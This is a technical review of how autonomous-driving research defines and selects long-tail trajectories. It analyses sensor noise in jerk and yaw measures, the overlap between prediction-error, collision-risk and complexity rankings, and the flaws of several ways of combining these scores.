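Raw jerk gets far noisier when positions are recorded more often, but even at two positions per second the noise is a serious problem for a score that takes a maximum. An eight-second nuScenes trajectory yields 14 values of jerk. If the positions have errors of 10 cm, the largest value, combined over both directions, would typically be about 8 m/s³ for a car that is really moving at constant velocity. If a driver goes almost at once from no braking to 8 m/s², the formula spreads the change over 1.5 s, so the recorded jerk peaks between 8 and 12 m/s³, depending on when the braking starts relative to the samples. A routine trajectory can therefore score about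 as high as an emergency stop.

Yaw rate is less sensitive to noise because it requires differencing the heading only once. At two samples per second, heading errors of 2 degrees give a yaw-rate error of about 0.1 rad/s, compared with a yaw rate of 0.4 rad/s in an ordinary junction turn.

Real errors are usually less harmful than these, because tracking software smooths positions and the errors in neighbouring positions then largely cancel. But *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) found the problem in NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings that SAML also uses. If the positions in one NGSIM recording were right, a driver would be switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In two later recordings, about 10% of the accelerations and decelerations are still stronger than 3 m/s².

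Measures that divide by speed or distance fail on cars that hardly move. According to the table's first row, a parked car in nuScenes can have an apparent speed of 0.3 m/s and an apparent acceleration of 1 m/s². If the two are at right angles, the curvature is 1 / 0.3², or 11 per metre, more than a hundred times that of the 12 m turn. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is also inflated. The parked car appears to travel nearly 3 m in eight seconds but finish 18 cm from where it started, a ratio of about 16, ten times that of a U-turn. Setting both measures to zero below a minimum speed or distance would prevent this.

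### Smoothing away the emergencies

Researchers usually reduce noise by smoothing the track before taking differences, but this can also remove the events they are looking for. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, extracted the paths of automated vehicles from Waymo's motion data. They treated jerk beyond 15 m/s³ in either direction and braking harder than 8 m/s² as anomalous. They then applied wavelet denoising, which splits a signal into slow and fast components and shrinks the fast ones, and the share of anomalies fell to nearly zero. This is reasonable for studying how cars behave at traffic lights, but the cleaned tracks are unlikely to show an emergency stop at full strength, because a driver who reaches 8 m/s² of braking in 0.3 s produces a jerk of about 27 m/s³, well above the threshold.

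Waymo's vehicle positions were already smoothed before release by software that uses both earlier and later frames to place each vehicle. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the data with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that the data contained too few abrupt decelerations and short gaps between vehicles. They argue that such smoothing suppresses hazard-induced braking in the data. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of smoothing, because the footage dates from 2023, while the Waymo data were collected before 2021, in several cities and with older driving software. Still, a ranking by jerk on these data may miss some of the sharpest braking.

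*SevDiff* (2026) applies lighter smoothing to drone recordings of a motorway in Nanjing, filmed at 24 frames per second. The sideways positions were noisy in 74.4% of 1,041 vehicle tracks. The paper's filter fits a short curve to 7 neighbouring speeds, or 11 sideways positions, and keeps the curve's middle value. This changed speeds by only 0.011 m/s on average, which *SevDiff* takes as confirmation that real decelerations kept their shape. That is convincing for speed, but jerk is much more sensitive, because shifting one speed value by 0.05 m/s at this frame rate alters the jerk by up to 58 m/s³.

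Measures of motion can be miscalculated even when the position data are clean. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes errors in the comfort check of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that tests driving systems in a simulator. A mismatch in sampling rates doubles every jerk value, and a short smoothing window amplifies noise. The quantity labelled yaw acceleration is a smoothed yaw rate, because the code never takes the derivative. The simulator also reports yaw in degrees, while the limits are in radians. The yaw rate of a gentle turn at 20 degrees per second (0.35 rad/s) therefore appears to be about 20 times the limit of 0.95 rad/s.

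### Smooth danger and harmless abruptness

Jerk and yaw rate, even if measured perfectly, describe only how a road user moved. A driver who turns through 90 degrees in three seconds at an empty junction has an average yaw rate of 0.52 rad/s and scores high, although there is nobody nearby to hit. If cars and pedestrians share one ranking, a pedestrian who spins round in half a second to look at a shop window scores even higher, because their yaw rate exceeds 3 rad/s. A pedestrian who stops from walking pace at the edge of the kerb decelerates at about 3 m/s², no harder than a car slowing for a traffic light.

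A low complexity score is also not a reliable sign of good driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons because a planner that barely moves stays within every comfort limit, while the benchmark's scenarios often call for hard braking or sharp swerving that exceeds those limits.

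The score can also be higher for a driver who prevents a crash than for the one who nearly causes it. Suppose a car runs a red light at a steady 14 m/s, and a driver on the crossing road brakes hard and stops just short of it. The first car's jerk and yaw rate are both zero, so its score is zero. The second car's trajectory ranks at the top because of the hard braking.

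## How far do the three measures pick out the same trajectories?

If the three measures selected mostly the same trajectories, a researcher could use whichever was easiest to compute. Rao and colleagues tested the overlap for SAIL on the nuScenes validation set. They ranked the trajectories by prediction error, collision risk and kinematic complexity, took the top 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of each ranking, and compared the subsets in pairs.

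### The overlap on nuScenes

The reported overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of trajectories that two subsets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two subsets of 100 trajectories share 10, then 190 trajectories appear in at least one, and the similarity is 10 / 190, or 5.3%.

| Pair of measures | Top 20% | Top 15% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
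| Error and risk | 10.7% | 8.3% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Error and complexity | 13.0% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Risk and complexity | 17.0% | 14.1% | 11.4% | 5.7% |

Coverage, the share of one subset that also appears in the other, shows more clearly how much a measure misses. When two subsets of n trajectories share s of them, the Jaccard similarity J is s / (2n − s). Solving for s / n gives

coverage = 2J / (1 + J)

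The 5% of trajectories with the largest prediction errors include 2.8% (0.028 / 1.014) of the 5% with the highest collision risk.

This is direct evidence that selecting by prediction error alone misses hazardous cases, provided that the risk score does find hazardous cases. SAIL's formula also gives high scores to cars that pass each other safely, so an unknown share of the missing 97% is harmless. The recordings contain no crashes from which to determine that share.

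At the top 5%, the error and complexity subsets have 9.2% of their trajectories in common, and the risk and complexity subsets 10.8%. Adding up each subset's overlaps with the other two shows that at least 88% of the error subset, 86% of the risk subset and 80% of the complexity subset appear in neither of the others.

### What unrelated measures would give

Two unrelated measures will still pick some of the same trajectories by chance. A random 5% of the trajectories would contain about 5% of those with the highest prediction error. In general, if two unrelated subsets each hold a share p of the data, each contains about a share p of the other, and their Jaccard similarity is about p / (2 − p). At the 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% cuts, this comes to 11.1%, 8.1%, 5.3% and 2.6%.

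The next table converts SAIL's figures to coverage, with the multiple of the chance level in brackets.

| Pair of measures | Top 20% | Top 15% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and risk | 19.3% (1.0) | 15.3% (1.0) | 9.9% (1.0) | 2.8% (0.6) |
| Error and complexity | 23.0% (1.2) | 18.7% (1.2) | 12.7% (1.3) | 9.2% (1.8) |
| Risk and complexity | 29.1% (1.5) | 24.7% (1.6) | 20.5% (2.0) | 10.8% (2.2) |
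| Unrelated measures | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Down to the top 10%, the subsets with the highest prediction error and the highest collision risk overlap about as much as two random selections would. At the top 5%, they overlap about half as much as random selections would, though this could be due to chance. If the validation set held 9,000 trajectories, each top-5% subset would have 450, and two random subsets of that size would share about 22, usually between 13 and 32. The reported overlap would correspond to about 12. Trajectories from the same scene also resemble each other, which makes large deviations from the expected overlap more likely.

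Similarity between the subsets would fall towards the extreme tail even if they were unrelated, because smaller random selections overlap less. The fall alone therefore doesn't support Rao and colleagues' interpretation that the three kinds of scenario become more distinct there. Between the top 20% and the top 5%, similarity drops by a factor of 4.3 for unrelated subsets, but by only 2.7 for error and complexity and 3.0 for risk and complexity. Relative to chance, these two pairs become more alike as the cut tightens. Only error and risk fit the interpretation, and only at the last cut.

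A weak, uniform relationship is enough to explain the rising multiples, so they do not show that the relationship gets stronger in the tail. Two normally distributed scores with a constant correlation of 0.2 would have Jaccard similarities of 16.5%, 13.0%, 9.4% and 5.5% at the four cuts, close to the figures for risk and complexity. At that correlation, one score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

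The SAIL paper also maps the model's internal representations using t-SNE, which places similar items close together in a two-dimensional plot. Trajectories from the three top 5% subsets form partly separate groups. This is weak evidence that the measures capture three naturally distinct kinds of difficulty, because training rewards the model for predicting each score from a separate set of features. Some separation would appear even if the scores were arbitrary.

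### Why error and risk come apart

The two formulas depend on distance and speed in different ways, which probably explains much of the low overlap. Errors in metres tend to be largest for fast cars on open roads, while inverse TTC is highest when vehicles are close together, where traffic is often slow.

The harmless passes also lower the overlap between the risk and error subsets, because a straight-line prediction is almost perfect for a car that holds its lane and speed. If such passes make up a good part of the risk subset, the overlap could even fall below chance.

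Risk and complexity have more in common. A driver who closes in on a slower car and then brakes late produces both a high inverse TTC and a high jerk. A recording error can also raise both scores. If one position in a nuScenes track is wrong by 1 m, the computed jerk can be off by up to 24 m/s³. The computed speed is off by 2 m/s, which can raise the inverse TTC with a neighbour 5 m away by up to 0.4 per second. Some of the overlap between these two measures may therefore come from recording errors.

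### Are the riskiest trajectories harder to predict?

Average errors on the high-risk subsets are another way to check how error and risk relate, but the two papers that give them report conflicting results. The table shows minADE / minFDE in metres at six seconds on nuScenes.

| Subset by collision risk | AMD, in its own paper | SAIL | Q-EANet, in the SAIL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.65 / 0.72 | 1.14 / 1.50 | 1.24 / 1.65 |
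| Top 2% | 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.28 / 1.70 | 1.25 / 1.80 |
| Top 3% | 0.70 / 0.87 | 1.21 / 1.65 | 1.21 / 1.72 |
| All | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.99 |

The final error on the riskiest 1% of trajectories is 18% below the average over all trajectories in AMD and 70% above it in SAIL. The results already differ at two seconds, when AMD's final error is 0.20 m on the riskiest 1% and 0.21 m overall, while SAIL's is 0.40 m on the riskiest 1% and 0.23 m overall.

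Rao and colleagues write that AMD's error on the high-risk subsets is slightly higher than its overall error, and they take this as a sign that the model has adapted to risky trajectories. At six seconds, only the average error on the top 2% and 3% is higher than the overall figure. The simpler explanation for these results is that the high-risk subsets are not especially hard to predict.

The two models are unlikely to be the cause, because their reported six-second errors match, both over all trajectories and in abrupt manoeuvres. Q-EANet, which has a different design, also does much worse on SAIL's risky subset. So the subsets probably contain different trajectories.

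AMD selects the trajectories with the lowest TTC and SAIL those with the highest inverse TTC, so both should select the same trajectories if they use the same TTC values.

The values could differ in at least two ways. SAIL's formula sets negative values to zero when road users move apart. If AMD's software instead sorted raw TTC values from the lowest upwards, cars that had already passed each other could end up at the top of its list. AMD's main text does not state which moments its TTC calculation covers. If it used only the two seconds of history, the danger might be over before the forecast began. SAIL's score also covers the forecast period, and conflicts that develop then are harder to foresee. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require the code or the lists of selected trajectories.

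SAIL's own figures are also inconsistent, by more than rounding can explain. At six seconds, its final error is 1.40 m on the riskiest 5% of trajectories and 0.79 m on the rest, which gives a weighted average of 0.82 m, but the reported average over all trajectories is 0.88 m. At four seconds, the average errors for the same two groups are 0.68 m and 0.30 m, which should give 0.32 m overall, but the table has 0.42 m.

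SAIL's error results are also hard to reconcile with its overlap test. At two seconds, its final error averages 0.37 m on the riskiest 5% of trajectories, 0.98 m on the 5% with the highest prediction error, and 0.19 m on the rest. If only 2.8% of the risky subset belongs to the high-error group, and those trajectories have that group's typical error, the other 97% must average about 0.35 m. Risky trajectories would then have nearly twice the error of ordinary ones but rarely rank in the top 5% by error. That is possible, but AMD's finding that risky trajectories are about as predictable as any others fits the overlap table better.

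Both papers agree that the riskiest 1% of trajectories is easier to predict than the top 2% as a whole. Safe passes at close range are a more likely explanation than the one Rao and colleagues suggest, which is that the most extreme group may include predictable dangers, such as cars that follow each other closely and steadily. Their formula gives a steady tailgater a score of zero, so such cars can't be in that group.

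*SafeShift* (2023) also supports the view that risky scenes are harder, but it tests ways to reduce the drop in performance on them. It scores whole scenes for safety, holds out the top 20% as a test set, and trains predictors on the rest. Predictors may do worse on the held-out scenes because those scenes are hard in themselves or because the predictors never trained on anything like them, and this design doesn't separate the two causes.

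### The choice of formula and of model

SAIL's overlap table uses one formula for each measure, but a different formula for the same measure can select different trajectories. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) applied two risk measures, a version of TTC and post-encroachment time, to the same generated encounters between cars and pedestrians. Post-encroachment time identified 21.3% fewer conflicts, mainly because it is undefined when someone brakes or swerves in time and the paths never cross. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets of conflicts is therefore at most 79%.

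The agreement can be far lower. When Jiao and colleagues tested TTC and the learned measure on German lane changes, the two sets of flagged conflicts had a Jaccard similarity of only 9%. Much of the gap arises because the learned measure flagged nearly nine times as many conflicts as TTC did, including 79% of those TTC flagged. Still, two measures of danger can overlap as little as SAIL's measures of danger and complexity do.

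The formula also matters when researchers assume that their measures are independent. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) sorts scores for choosing training data into three families, based on hand-written rules, disagreement among models, and the rarity of the driver's action. The paper calls the three approaches "orthogonal", meaning that they capture unrelated things, but does not report how much they overlap. Their definitions make the claim doubtful. The rule-based family includes a score for jerk and sudden changes in yaw rate, and the rarity score is high for unusual combinations of acceleration and yaw rate, so an emergency stop or a sharp swerve should score high on both.

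The rule-based family also has a risk score that multiplies relative position and relative velocity as SAIL's does, but does not divide by the squared distance, so it ranks encounters very differently. It gives 3,000 to two cars 100 m apart that approach at 30 m/s, and 2.2 to a car rolling at 1.1 m/s towards another 2 m ahead. SAIL's formula reverses the order, giving the first pair 0.3 per second and the second 0.55.

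The error ranking also depends on the reference model. SAIL acknowledges this but tests overlap with only Trajectron++. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the ranking changes with the model. It used two planners, Poutine and RAP, which propose a path for the automated car itself. It ran both on 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of unusual driving, and compared the scenes in which each did worst.

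The three criteria were the average distance from the recorded driver's path over five seconds, the rating score that comes with the dataset, and a human judgment of whether the planner's path added a danger that the recorded driver had avoided. The last column of the table gives the share expected if the two planners' lists were unrelated.

| Criterion for a bad scene | Scenes on each list | Scenes on both | Share of RAP's list also on Poutine's | Chance |
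|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, worst 10% | 16 | 9 | 56% | 11% |
| Rating score, worst 10% | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Displacement, worst 50% | 76 | 46 | 61% | 50% |
| Rating score, worst 50% | 76 | 53 | 70% | 50% |
| Added danger | 63 for RAP, 80 for Poutine | 46 | 73% | 53% |

Relative to chance, selecting the worst 10% of scenes by displacement is the most consistent criterion, with about five times the expected overlap, compared with 1.4 times for human judgements of added danger. Sun and colleagues instead conclude that added danger identifies difficult scenes most consistently, because it has the highest overlap, at 73%. But the judges found added danger in about half of all scenes, and two unrelated lists of that length would share about half their entries. These comparisons are imprecise, since the worst 3% by displacement had only one scene in common out of five.

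Two models ranked by the same measure share 56% of their worst 10%, so a different reference model might replace nearly half of SAIL's error subset. The comparison is loose, since a planner chooses a path for its own car and a predictor forecasts someone else's. SAIL's three measures share between 10% and 20% at the same 10% cutoff, so changing the measure seems to alter the selection much more than changing the model does.

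### Agreement with human judgement

The same study found that, within one planner's output, large errors go with danger as people judge it, especially for the largest errors. The relationship is weaker across planners. Poutine stays closest to the recorded driver, with an average error of 2.44 m over five seconds, but adds at least one danger in 65% of scenes. RAP has a larger error, 2.62 m, but adds a danger in only 51%.

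Within one planner, the link between prediction error and danger follows partly from how danger was judged. The judges looked for dangers that the recorded driver's path did not have, so a planner that copied the driver exactly could not add any. SAIL's collision risk, by contrast, describes the recorded traffic, and a driver's real path through a dangerous moment can be easy to predict.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) compared simple scores with people's judgement, also on nuScenes. Five people each judged 1,000 pairs of scenarios, choosing the one in which road users interacted more. The researchers trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the validation set. They then measured how well various scores matched this ranking by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

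The scores included time to collision (TTC), the largest acceleration and the error of a learned predictor, which roughly correspond to the three measures. None of these three reached a correlation of 0.3. Another score, which reached 0.83, measures how much the predicted behaviour of other road users shifts when the recorded car's past changes. It may have an advantage because it relies on a trajectory predictor, and the researchers also built the model of human judgement on a prediction framework.

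People were choosing scenarios with more interaction, not more danger, so a low correlation with their choices doesn't mean TTC fails as a risk measure. It also doesn't show how well the simple scores agree with one another, because two scores that each have a correlation of 0.3 with a third ranking can have any correlation with each other between −0.82 and 1. Ding and colleagues had all the scores needed to compute that correlation, but they report only the comparison with people.

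## How can the measures be combined into one definition?

The three measures select largely different trajectories, so anyone who wants a single long tail must decide how far a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. Researchers have tried keeping a separate list for each measure, multiplying scores, training a network to output one score, and adding scores with user-adjustable weights.

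Three invented trajectories illustrate how much this choice matters. A car at a red light starts moving later than the model predicted. A car crosses a junction at a steady speed and narrowly misses a car on the crossing road, and neither driver reacts. A van cuts into a short gap and then brakes.

| Trajectory | Error rank | Risk rank | Complexity rank | Average error | End-point rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
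| Late start at the light | 99% | 20% | 50% | 4.0 m | 0.10 |
| Near miss at the junction | 30% | 99% | 20% | 0.3 m | 0.05 |
| Cut-in with braking | 93% | 93% | 93% | 2.0 m | 0.50 |

Each rank is the share of the dataset that scores lower on that measure. End-point rarity runs from 0 for the most ordinary end point to 1 for the most unusual.

### Separate lists and their union

For both AMD and SAIL, Rao and colleagues report results on separate lists for each measure. These results show where a model has improved, but they don't determine whether a given trajectory belongs to the tail. The obvious rule is to take the union of the lists, counting a trajectory if it appears on any of them.

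The union of the top 5% on each measure includes the late start and the near miss but excludes the cut-in, which ranks in the top 7% on all three. Yet if the measures were unrelated, only about one trajectory in 2,900 would rank that high on all three, while one in 100 ranks in the top 1% on a given measure.

The union is also large, at about 14% of the data. Three lists of 5% would hold 15% if they shared nothing, and the pairwise overlaps that Rao and colleagues report for SAIL on nuScenes reduce that by only about one percentage point.

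| Share on each list | Share in the union |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9–14.0% |
| 10% | 25.7–26.7% |
| 15% | 36.2–38.5% |
| 20% | 45.7–49.6% |

The ranges arise because the number of trajectories on all three lists is unknown. The loosest cutoff puts nearly half the dataset in the "tail", a share that Sun and colleagues consider too large to represent hard long-tail cases. Each list would have to stop at about 1.7% to keep the union at 5%. SAIL's manoeuvre groups alone seem to hold at least a seventh of the data, so using them instead of a top 5% by complexity would make the union even larger.

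Requiring a trajectory to be on all three lists is too strict. At the 5% cut, at most 0.14% of the data would qualify, or about a dozen trajectories in a set of 9,000.

At least 92% of the trajectories in the 5% union are on only one list, so an average error over the union mixes cases that have little in common. The union also doesn't combine scores across measures, so it excludes a trajectory that falls just below the cutoff on every measure, however unusual the combination. Using the same cutoff for each measure implies that the 5% with the largest errors matter as much as the 5% with the highest risk. Someone who cares mainly about safety could instead take the top 10% by risk and the top 1% by error.

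### Multiplying difficulty and rarity

Lian, Zhang and Li (2025), in *CDKFormer*, combine two scores into one:

S = √(S_d × S_r)

The difficulty S_d is the average displacement error of an unnamed trained prediction model. The rarity S_r measures how unusual the trajectory's end point is. A Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of six bell-shaped distributions, approximates the distribution of end points in the training data. S_r is the negative logarithm of the mixture's density at the end point, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an end point far from all six peaks scores high.

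The cut-in scores √(2.0 × 0.50) = 1.0, the late start 0.63 and the near miss 0.12. This reverses the result of the union, because a product is high only if both factors are. The late start has twice the error of the cut-in, but its end point is only one fifth as rare. A trajectory with a rarity of 0 gets a tail score of 0 even if the model's prediction was off by 20 m.

The square root doesn't affect the ranking. It matters only when the score is used as a training weight, where it narrows the gap between ordinary and extreme cases.

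When prediction error and rarity are multiplied, doubling the error always makes up for halving the rarity score. This trade-off is hard to interpret because the rarity score is logarithmic. Ignoring the rescaling, the rarity score doubles when an event goes from one in 100 to one in 10,000, so doubling the prediction error for a one-in-100 event counts as much as making the event a hundred times rarer. Lian and colleagues give no reason for this trade-off, and it would change if they measured rarity differently.

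The formula does not measure danger, so the near miss comes last. Multiplying the score by inverse TTC would make it zero whenever no neighbour is getting closer, as when a driver swerves around a dog on an empty road.

Judging rarity by the end point alone also ignores how the car got there. A car that makes an emergency stop from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s² stops after 15 m. A car crawling at 2.5 m/s also covers 15 m in six seconds, so the two get the same rarity score.

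Lian and colleagues checked what the score selects on Argoverse 2 by comparing the 10% of trajectories in the tail with the 10% in the head. Over the observed five seconds, the standard deviation of speed was 1.10 m/s for tail vehicles and 0.05 m/s for head vehicles. Headings varied by 13.1 degrees in the tail and 0.6 degrees in the head. The average speed relative to surrounding traffic was 5.6 m/s in the tail and 0.8 m/s in the head. Only the net change in heading did not differ, probably because left and right turns cancel out in the average.

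This shows that the score finds more active driving than the head end contains, which is easy to achieve. Vehicles whose speed hardly varies and barely differs from their neighbours' are probably mostly standing still, so almost any moving car would look active beside them. Also, 73% of the tail vehicles drove straight on. A comparison with average trajectories would have been more informative.

The prediction results give little support for using the product as a definition. The table shows minFDE₆ on Argoverse 2, with the tail selected by the tail score itself. QCNet is an established predictor that Park and colleagues also used for GALTraj.

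| Model | All | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.41 m | 2.77 m | 3.55 m |
| QCNet, errors weighted by the tail score | 1.44 m | 2.75 m | 3.50 m |
| QCNet with FEND | 1.43 m | 2.73 m | 3.46 m |
| CDKFormer without its tail branch | 1.42 m | 2.60 m | 2.94 m |
| CDKFormer | 1.42 m | 2.58 m | 2.92 m |

CDKFormer's final error is 18% lower than QCNet's on the top 5% and almost the same over all cases. But the tail branch, the part of the network that trains on errors weighted by the tail score, contributes only 0.02 m of the 0.63 m gain. Weighting QCNet's errors by the score reduces its error by 0.05 m on the top 5% but increases it by 0.03 m overall. Most of CDKFormer's advantage must come from other parts of its design, including extra inputs that describe how far the vehicle's speed and heading depart from their earlier values and from those of the surrounding traffic. Lian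 and colleagues also didn't test difficulty or rarity alone, so their results don't show whether the product of the two works better than either one.

A definition can set a strict condition that every scene must meet, instead of multiplying the measures so that a low value on one only reduces the total score. For *nuReasoning*, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) rated the difficulty of 30-second clips from 1 to 10, with the highest scores for highly challenging or rare scenes. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them. A scene also had to change how the recording car drove, so scenes that didn't were excluded, however rare they were.

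### A learned index

In SAML, by Rao and colleagues, a neural network learns how to combine measures from the observed history into a single number, the Tail Index. Eight of these measures describe the vehicle's own motion. Six describe its interactions, including inverse TTC and two terms that compare the actual gaps with the minimum distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

Because of these distance terms, SAML can register the motorway tailgater to whom inverse TTC gives a score of zero. The lengthwise term is

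risk = 1 − (1 + shortfall / (β × safe distance))^(−α)

where the shortfall is the number of metres missing from the safe distance, and α and β set how steeply the risk rises. With a safe distance of 60 m, a gap of 10 m and both constants set to 1, the risk is 0.45. With these constants it can't exceed 0.5, the value when no gap is left.

Three other interaction measures describe the surroundings: the average inverse TTC over all pairs of road users, the density of nearby traffic, and how unsteadily nearby road users move. A parked car's index can therefore rise when two other vehicles nearly collide down the street.

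The network handles motion and interaction in two separate paths and then merges them. Both paths are Bayesian, which means that each connection in the network has a bell curve of plausible strengths in place of a single number. Training starts from a fixed curve, the prior. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained curves have moved from the prior. The share of the motion path in the merged result is

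α_motion = exp(λ·KL_motion) / (exp(λ·KL_motion) + exp(λ·KL_interaction))

and the interaction path gets the rest. If the divergences are 120 and 100 and the constant λ is 0.1, motion gets a share of 0.88 and interaction 0.12. A final layer turns the weighted sum into one positive number.

The next table shows this step for the three trajectories. It uses invented path outputs, each reduced to a single number, and omits the final layer.

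| Trajectory | Motion path | Interaction path | Equal shares | Shares of 0.88 and 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start at the light | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Near miss at the junction | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| Cut-in with braking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The near miss ranks first when the measures have equal weights, but the cut-in ranks first by a wide margin when the weights are unequal. Although the late start has the largest prediction error, it ranks last either way because the car stood still throughout the observed history.

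The weighting gives every trajectory the same shares, because the divergence depends on the network's trained connections and not on the input. It therefore doesn't emphasise individual rare trajectories, although Rao and colleagues expect the Bayesian design to emphasise rare cases. A large divergence often means that the path learned a lot from the data, which narrows the curves, so it doesn't indicate high uncertainty, even though they describe the weighting as guided by uncertainty.

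The network needs a training signal that tells it which trajectories should score high, and Rao and colleagues give one in the appendix to their paper. For each batch of B trajectories, they sort the Tail Index values, separately sort the model's average displacement errors, and compare the two sorted lists:

loss = (1/B) · Σ | i-th smallest index − i-th smallest error |

The loss is meant to make the index rise with the error. As printed, it only measures how well the distributions of index and error values match, because sorting the two sets separately discards which index belongs to which trajectory.

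The three trajectories make a small batch, with errors of 4.0 m for the late start, 0.3 m for the near miss and 2.0 m for the cut-in. If the network outputs 0.3, 4.0 and 2.0, the late start has the largest error and the lowest index, while the near miss has the smallest error and the highest index. But both sorted lists are 0.3, 2.0, 4.0, so the loss is zero. If the network instead outputs exactly a tenth of each error (0.4, 0.03 and 0.2), the order is correct, but the loss is about 1.9. Rao and colleagues say the loss is robust to the absolute scale of the error, but with this formula the loss increases with a difference in scale and is unaffected by a wrong order.

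In training, the formula pushes the highest index in a batch towards the largest error, even if the two belong to different trajectories, which reinforces the network's existing ranking. The index also influences the forecast, so the ordinary prediction loss can make it useful in some way, but that loss doesn't require a high index to mean "long-tail". The flaw matters because SAML sorts trajectories into motion categories by percentiles of the index. The software may differ from the printed formula. A simple fix is to compare each index with the error of the same trajectory, or to train on pairs, as Li and colleagues did for their risk score.

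Even a repaired loss would work against the purpose of the index. Rao and colleagues reject labels based on prediction error because these "inherit the biases of a specific model", and they present the Tail Index as independent of any model. An index trained to follow SAML's own errors would predict those errors, and its target would shift whenever the model improved. Danger would raise the index only to the extent that it made a trajectory harder to predict, so the near miss at the junction, with an error of 0.3 m, should get a low index.

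Rao and colleagues show two failures of SAML, both involving reversing. In one, a vehicle unexpectedly reverses on a two-way road, and SAML predicts that it will drive forward. In the other, a vehicle stands at an angle that suggests it is about to back into a parking space. SAML predicts that it will reverse, but the vehicle edges forward to adjust its position. They conclude that the model can recognise a rare situation but struggles to work out what the driver intends when the cues conflict. The second case fits this conclusion, but the first may have a simpler cause, since the measures of abrupt motion don't detect steady reversing. Weighting danger against rarity better would not have helped in either case, because a score for how unusual a situation is doesn't predict which way the car will go.

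### Scores with adjustable weights

The remaining option is to publish several scores and let users set the weights. Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ScenarioCharacterization*, released an open-source toolkit that does this for any trajectory dataset with a converter for its format. They demonstrated it on 5,000 scenarios each from Waymo's motion data, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan (a planning dataset related to nuScenes). A converter for nuScenes exists, but they left that dataset out of the comparison because it has too few annotated scenes.

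The toolkit computes features along two axes. The individual axis covers speed, acceleration, jerk, deviation from the speed limit, waiting time at points where paths cross, trajectory type, and the prediction error of a Kalman filter. The interaction axis covers time to collision, time headway, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, the time to a shared conflict point, and actual collisions. Prediction error and abrupt motion therefore share an axis, but users can separate them by adding another. The toolkit can also score altered versions of a recorded scene.

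On each axis, the toolkit caps every feature at a threshold, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. It merges the two axes into a combined score, which extends the one from *SafeShift*. This score gives more weight to road users near a chosen vehicle, such as the recording car, and to interactions with pedestrians and cyclists.

The caps have a surprisingly large effect. The next table shows each measure for the three invented trajectories as a multiple of its threshold, the 90th percentile, and adds up the multiples for each trajectory.

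| Trajectory | Error | Risk | Complexity | Sum without caps | Sum with each capped at 1 | Capped, risk weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start at the light | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Near miss at the junction | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Cut-in with braking | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Without caps, the near miss ranks first. With caps, no choice of weights can rank it above the cut-in, which already has the maximum score on every measure. In a capped sum, danger offsets a lack of abruptness at a fixed rate up to the threshold, and any danger beyond that adds nothing to the score.

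Some caps are unavoidable, because the deceleration needed to avoid a crash grows without limit as the gap closes. Navarro and colleagues cap it at 20 m/s², far harder than an ordinary car can brake, and fewer than 5% of interactions of each type reach the cap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which selects interactive scenarios for testing driving systems, caps each component lower, between the 75th and 90th percentiles, so the top 10% to 25% of scenarios tie on each one. Caps this low make the score favour scenes in which a lot is going on over scenes with one extreme event.

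That score usefully weights each change in the car's acceleration or steering by the inverse distance to the nearest road user, so hard braking 5 m from a cyclist counts ten times as much as the same braking when the nearest road user is 50 m away. This filters out much of the harmless abrupt driving that a pure complexity score picks up. But the score also increases with the distance to the car's destination, which is unrelated to danger.

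Weighting the toolkit's individual and interaction scores equally doesn't give them equal influence. On Waymo's data, the individual scores are most often near 4 and extend past 15, while the interaction scores cluster around 0 and rarely exceed 5. A plain sum would rank scenes mostly by how individual vehicles move.

The toolkit scores a scene by averaging the scores of all its scored road users, so a crowded scene with a near-collision can rank below a small scene of ordinary traffic. Suppose a scene has 50 road users, two of whom nearly collide and score 10 each, while the others score 0.1 each. The scene scores about 0.5, whereas a scene with four cars in brisk but ordinary traffic that score 1 each scores 1. Ranking road users or pairs, which the toolkit also scores, is better for finding single dangerous encounters.

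Navarro and colleagues also describe a way to avoid mixing units. They split each feature's distribution into bands at chosen percentiles, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and label each road user by band. A pedestrian who turns quickly is then compared only with other pedestrians. The separation also matters for the feature that measures difference from the speed limit, because for pedestrians that difference mostly reflects the limit itself.

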